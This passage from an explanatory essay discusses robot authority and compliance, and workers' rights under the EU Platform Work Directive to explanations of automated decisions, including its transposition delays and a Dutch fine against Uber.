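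Conversely, people may ignore a robot that they ought to follow, so compliance doesn't measure authority. In a 2021 experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, a robot tried to persuade participants to change their answers in tests of attention and memory. It succeeded more often when it acted as a peer than when it claimed authority over them and controlled their rewards and penalties.

Fear can also produce compliance. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe interviews in a dozen countries with drivers who get their work through apps. Drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. An app that can cut off a driver's income has power over her, but, as with a robber, that power alone doesn't give it the right to tell her what to do.

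Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. A malfunction warning may matter more to the person carrying the table than a reason for each turn. If the robot says "my rear camera has failed", she knows to stop relying on it for obstacles behind it, which she would not learn from any explanation of a single turn.

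### Who explains a machine's decisions to workers

Some workers already have a legal right to reasons for decisions that software makes about them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers people who get paid work through digital platforms such as delivery apps. It requires member states to give these people a right to an oral or written explanation, "without undue delay", of any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports.

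The directive limits this to systems used for decisions that significantly affect workers, such as decisions about their pay, safety, working time or access to assignments. A single instruction to turn left would not normally qualify, and most people carrying a table with a robot would not be covered unless a platform organised their work. But if a removal worker got her jobs through a platform, and it suspended her because a robot reported that she kept ignoring its directions, she would be entitled to written reasons by the day the suspension took effect. She could also ask for a review, and the platform would have two weeks to reply.

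The platform owes her these reasons, and the directive defines a platform as "a natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. The platform must also give her access to a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss how the decision came about. The app could not lawfully suspend her or close her account by itself, because a human being has to take those decisions.

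All but four EU member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting these rules into national law, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law.

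The delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Workers in the late countries still have some protection from the EU's data protection rules, which already restrict decisions that an algorithm takes alone. Those rules also made Uber liable for what its software did. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing them (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*).

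The worker's legal claim to reasons is against the company, but this doesn't show that a machine can't owe anyone a justification. If a human dispatcher had recommended the suspension, her legal claim would normally still be against the company, and the dispatcher might also owe her an explanation personally. Lawmakers also have practical reasons for choosing the company, since it can pay a fine, compensate the worker and change the system.

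The directive does show that a worker can have an enforceable claim to the reasons for a machine's decision before anyone decides whether the machine has duties. If the robot wrote the explanation and it turned out to be false, the worker would complain to the platform, which could not answer the complaint by blaming the robot.
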